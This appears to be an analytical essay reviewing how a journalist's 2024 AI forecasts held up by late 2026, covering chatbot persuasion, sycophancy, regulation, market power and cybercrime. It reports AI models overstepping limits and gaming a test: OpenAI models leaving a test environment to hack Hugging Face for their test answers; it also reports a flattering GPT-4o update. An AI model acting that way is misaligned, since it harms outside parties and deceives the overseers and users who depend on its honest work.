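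In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

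These effects are larger than those of ordinary political ads, but the researchers recruited people to have the conversations, whereas a campaign would have to attract voters to its chatbot. Bode and Groome report that only 8 percent of US adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If a biased chatbot reached all of them and moved each by 3.9 points, the average across all adults would shift by about 0.3 points. Search engines could reach more people, since about two in five voters had received election details in an AI search summary, according to a survey cited by Xinhua.

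Kahn's warning about persuasive chatbots in politics has partly held up. Chatbots can persuade people, but there is little evidence that campaigns have used them to do so on a large scale. In April 2025, Kahn and Sharon Goldman wrote in Fortune that OpenAI would stop testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Instead, OpenAI would restrict political campaigning through its terms of use and monitor for violations.

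Kahn also hoped that the same power could be used for good, writing in the newsletter that AI could help break down filter bubbles and persuade people to abandon conspiracy theories. At the launch event he said a Cornell study had found that an hour with a chatbot weakened such beliefs for four months and worked better than human experts. He seems to have misremembered *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, of whom only Pennycook was at Cornell. In that study, 2,190 believers talked to a chatbot for about eight minutes on average. Their belief fell by about 20 percent and was still down two months later. The study did not compare the chatbot with human experts.

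The result is still impressive, and the chatbot didn't talk people out of believing in true conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra program, which suggested that the truth had an advantage. But in a 2026 follow-up with 2,724 Americans, Costello and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as effectively as it could lower it. Telling the standard model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead people.

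The major chatbots have mostly given accurate information about elections. In the Brennan Center's tests, they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. Bode and Groome write that Kevin Greene of Princeton found the chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, though they did worse in Spanish. That still leaves about one error in every 12 to 20 answers, which is a lot when a voter needs a polling place or a deadline. Kahn's hopeful forecast has partly held up. Chatbots can correct false beliefs, but nobody has shown that they are reducing polarization across a country.

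### Flattery and filter bubbles

Kahn warned that chatbots trained to be agreeable "can wind up confirming mistaken or biased beliefs". In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised users' ideas so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. This is the kind of incentive problem Kahn had described, since people reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

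The problem went beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they rated its answers as better.

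Steve Rathje and colleagues tested how chatbots affect political views in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), a study of 3,285 people. Short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. But people preferred the flattering chatbots and thought they were unbiased. That preference is a problem for Kahn's proposal, reported by LS:N Global, that chatbots should "counter-program our preexisting beliefs, maybe a bit", because a company that followed his advice could lose users to one that didn't.

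The evidence so far supports his warning about flattery. It is too early to say whether personal assistants will strengthen filter bubbles, since these experiments lasted minutes and most people also hear other views from colleagues, relatives and the news. To find out, a study would need to follow people who rely on one assistant for a year or more.

### Paying for answers

Kahn wanted regulators to ban companies from paying for chatbots to recommend their products or endorse their views, and he preferred subscriptions to advertising. He told Alation that letting the Democratic or Republican party pay OpenAI or Google to shape answers to political questions could undermine democracy.

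Advertising has come to chatbots, but in a milder form than Kahn warned about. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that advertisers would not influence answers and that ads would be separate, labeled and kept away from sensitive topics such as health or politics. Kahn's warning about parties buying answers cannot be scored, because it depended on companies selling them. However, these protections are company policy, which a company can change under pressure to raise revenue.

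Campaigns have found a way to influence chatbots' answers without paying the chatbots' owners. Run for Something, a left-wing advocacy group, launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has published research on which sources the models cite most often. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director told The Atlantic, as quoted by Xinhua.

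A chatbot's owner, or an employee, can also bias its answers directly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the model's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so obviously out of place, but a slight slant like the one in the Cornell experiment would have been much harder to spot.

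## Have corporate power, regulation and the gravest risks gone as he expected?

Most of Kahn's warnings apply only if governments fail to regulate AI well. By early December 2026 the United States had no federal law setting safety standards for the most advanced models, which fits what he expected under Trump. But the White House had begun to decide case by case which models companies could release, which he didn't foresee.

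### The White House changes course

In the autumn of 2024 Kahn told Alation that Trump, if elected, would probably cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. Kahn and Forlini (2026) describe in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* how Trump's advisers then took a hands-off approach, partly because they doubted the safety warnings.

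Their attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test new models for 30 days before release. One clause ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*.

Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos or Fable, the public version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), and the company disabled them for everyone, including its own staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. OpenAI said the government had also asked it to hold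 back GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released widely on 9 July.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, called this effectively a licensing regime, with officials apparently inventing the rules as they went. Its legal basis was also weak. When the White House first intervened over Mythos, it had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The June restriction did rely on a legal power, export controls, but these exist to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to checking whether a model is safe.

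The administration has since added some structure. In September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new name is not evidence that AI has passed human ability. The same day, the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). By early December the task force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

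Kahn's forecast for a Trump presidency has partly come true. Trump revoked Biden's order, and no law replaced it. But his officials have also intervened more forcefully than that order did, taking a product off the market for more than two weeks, whereas the order mainly required companies to report to the government.

Kahn also thought Trump might back "a kind of Manhattan project" to reach AGI before China. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project in his order. The department had already announced nine supercomputers at three national laboratories, built with technology companies, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. One will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. The mission only partly matches Kahn's forecast, because its purpose is scientific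 discovery and private companies are still the ones trying to build AGI.

### Congress, the states and Brussels

Kahn wanted Congress to set general principles and leave the details to an agency, which could revise its rules as the technology changed without a new law. Congress hasn't done this. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

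*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals that were under discussion by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards.

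The states have moved faster, which worried Kahn because he didn't want fifty different AI laws. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models in 2025, and Illinois lawmakers followed with a version that adds outside audits, according to thezvi's *AI #170*. Efforts to override state laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz tried again that September with a framework to prevent "burdensome" state rules, described in Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*, and in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).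 None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks.

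However, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Kahn had liked these rules best. He told Alation that it was sensible to focus on how companies use AI and how risky each use is, and to regulate the model itself only when it is very general.

Kahn predicted that governments would act in the next few years, with the US perhaps behind. This has held up so far, but he did not say what would count as action, which made the prediction easy to meet. If he meant an act of Congress, it is too early to say. His forecast about the EU's law cannot be scored because he said companies might adopt it as a global standard or might do without the European market, which covers most of the possible outcomes. American states have so far borrowed more from California than from the EU.

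### The robot tax

Kahn's most original proposal is his robot tax, which only growing companies would pay. Suppose two insurers with 2,000 employees each install the same AI system for handling claims and lay off 500 workers. The insurer whose annual profit rises from $100 million to $120 million pays the tax, while the one whose profit falls from $100 million to $60 million is exempt because it may have needed to cut jobs to survive.

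In the Alation interview, Kahn gave the trigger for the tax as growing profits, but in his summary for the Next Big Idea Club he gave it as growing sales. If the second insurer's sales had risen while its profits fell, it would owe the tax only under the sales version.

Satyen Sangani, Alation's chief executive, objected that it is hard to show that AI caused a layoff. Kahn replied that the tax office wouldn't need to show it. It would presume that automation was the cause if a company was adopting AI, increasing its profits and shedding many workers at the same time. He admitted that this was crude but thought it more practical than economists' proposals to calculate the competitive advantage of machines over people. The presumption would sometimes be wrong. A growing company that cut many jobs by closing an unpopular product line would owe the tax if it was adopting AI elsewhere in the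 business, as most large companies now are.

Sangani also warned about side effects. When a US law required food makers to label sesame, some added sesame flour to their products because that was easier than keeping it out. A company facing a robot tax could avoid layoffs and instead shrink its workforce by not replacing people who leave. Kahn's tax would not cover this, which is a serious weakness because the best evidence of harm from AI so far is a fall in young people's employment that is probably due in large part to weaker hiring.

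No country seems to have adopted such a tax. South Korea came closest in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Kahn's other main proposals were a strong national agency and an international one that would help countries use AI safely and "call out those that don't". The EU's AI Office has some of the powers he wanted, while Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but can't block them. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it only advises. The condition Kahn attached to his warnings about inequality and corporate power therefore holds in the United States.

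### Has power become more concentrated?

In August 2024 Kahn saw Microsoft, Google and Meta as the leaders, with OpenAI as the one new entrant and Anthropic as a smaller company aligned with Amazon. That ranking is out of date, because the strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In May 2026 Fortune headlined a feature by Kahn with the claim that Microsoft had "lost its way in the AI race".

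Anthropic's rise is the biggest surprise. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the company's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November, according to The Wall Street Journal, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Axios reported in October that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI reflected a similar adjustment, so the companies may be about the same size.

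The older tech giants still control most of the computing power. Meta alone expected to spend about $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, even with the higher figure for OpenAI. Both younger companies rent much of their computing power from larger ones. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, so the success of Anthropic and OpenAI also enriches the companies they overtook.

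Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are evidence on the other side. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December, and the best American one, from Amazon, was about six months behind. With a gap that short, a leading AI company can't easily keep its knowledge to itself. But Amodei argues that open models only partly solve the problem, because people still need a lot of computing power to run them. Kahn also noted in July that the most capable open models were all Chinese, which leaves Western companies with an awkward choice.

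AI companies have also become a force in elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Although the industry is divided, the security expert Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, thinks its money will make national regulation ineffective. That may be too pessimistic, because the proposals in Congress became tougher after he wrote this, but none has passed. Irwin, of Transformer, expects AI spending in the 2028 elections to far exceed that in the midterms.

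The forecast that power would become more concentrated has proved partly right. A few companies control most of the money and computing power in AI, but two of them are newcomers, and their technical lead over open models is short. It is too early to say whether winner-take-all markets will spread through the rest of the economy, as the publisher's description predicted. The idea that companies already ahead in AI would pull further ahead has held up for Google and OpenAI but not for Microsoft or Meta, at least as makers of leading models.

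Critics dispute Kahn's view that regulation would help. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking rules so burdensome that only it could easily comply, which would protect it from competitors. Amodei answers that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller developers. Kahn sided with Amodei in August, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety and labor laws.

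The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model. The cost of computing power already keeps most companies out, so safety rules probably wouldn't change the number of leading developers much in either direction. That weakens both Sacks's objection and Kahn's claim that the right regulation would stop power from concentrating. Antitrust action or public computing centers might do more than a safety agency, which wouldn't make chips cheaper.

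### Cybercrime and bioterrorism

In 2024 Kahn expected badly governed AI to boost cybercrime, and in July 2026 he was more specific. He wrote that the safeguards on open models are easy to remove, and that an open model would probably be able to carry out hacks by itself within months. He concluded that "we are almost certainly heading for trouble." Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected the same.

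On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, and others bought illicit access to closed ones. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

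The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Kahn's forecast that AI would boost cybercrime has held up so far. He made it conditional on bad regulation, though, and it is less clear that regulation was to blame. An American safety law could make closed models harder to misuse, but it couldn't recall a Chinese model that people around the world have already downloaded.

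Kahn called the added risk of bioterrorism slight and thought AI's benefits for health far outweighed it. No bioterrorist attack seems to have relied on AI so far. But such attacks are so rare that a few years without one would be likely even if AI had doubled the risk, so it is too early to say whether the added risk is slight. Developers have become more cautious than his wording suggests. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

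### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They were looking for the answers to their test. Nobody had told them to attack the company, although OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test.

In a commentary for Fortune, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called it the first cyberattack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI" (Toner, 2026). Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group was less alarmed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez, for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, couldn't sustain themselves and shut down when OpenAI intervened.

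Both descriptions are accurate, but Jackson's is only partly reassuring. An AI system without goals of its own can still do harm by pursuing an assigned goal in ways its developer never intended. Being able to shut a system down helps only if someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI seems to have taken the incident seriously, since it paused parts of its training for two weeks and still had some of its largest training runs on hold in mid-August.

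The response also exposed a problem for regulators. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open model because American models refused some of its requests. A request to analyze an attack can look a lot like a request to prepare one, so stricter safeguards could hinder defenders as well as attackers unless companies find a reliable way to tell them apart.

### Was the existential threat "remote"?

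The incident doesn't show whether Kahn was right to call the chance of an existential threat "remote" but not zero, and neither does the lack of a catastrophe so far. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year and another at 2 percent. Over the 29 months since the book came out, the first would have put the chance of no catastrophe at 99.8 percent and the second at about 95 percent. Someone who began evenly split between the two views should now favor the first by only 51 to 49. Even a catastrophe wouldn't strictly refute Kahn, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

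A near miss is better evidence about the risk of disaster than a year without incidents. People who doubted that a model would break out of a test and attack an outside company should now raise their estimate of the danger, while researchers who had long predicted such an incident have less reason to change theirs. For Kahn's forecast, the incident makes one step toward disaster more plausible, but a threat to humanity would also require AI systems that people couldn't shut down.

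### How Kahn's coverage has changed

Kahn's views on regulation have changed little. In 2024 he told Alation that SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, was "a step in the right direction", though he would have preferred a federal law. In August 2026 he was still arguing for federal safety rules. He rejected the idea that they would make the United States lose its race with China, noting that America had won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

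He has, however, given much more attention to the danger of losing control of AI. In 2024 he wrote that work on existential risk shouldn't crowd out work on more immediate problems. Judging by the headlines of his Fortune newsletters, in early 2025 he was concerned about the security of open models and unsure whether governments had chosen a path to "prosperity or disaster". By July 2026 he and Forlini were calling OpenAI's disclosure "terrifying". In his November article on the singularity, Kahn described "a feeling the technology is moving too fast to control or understand". He gave no new probability of catastrophe in his July and August newsletters, so it is unclear whether he still considers the risk remote.
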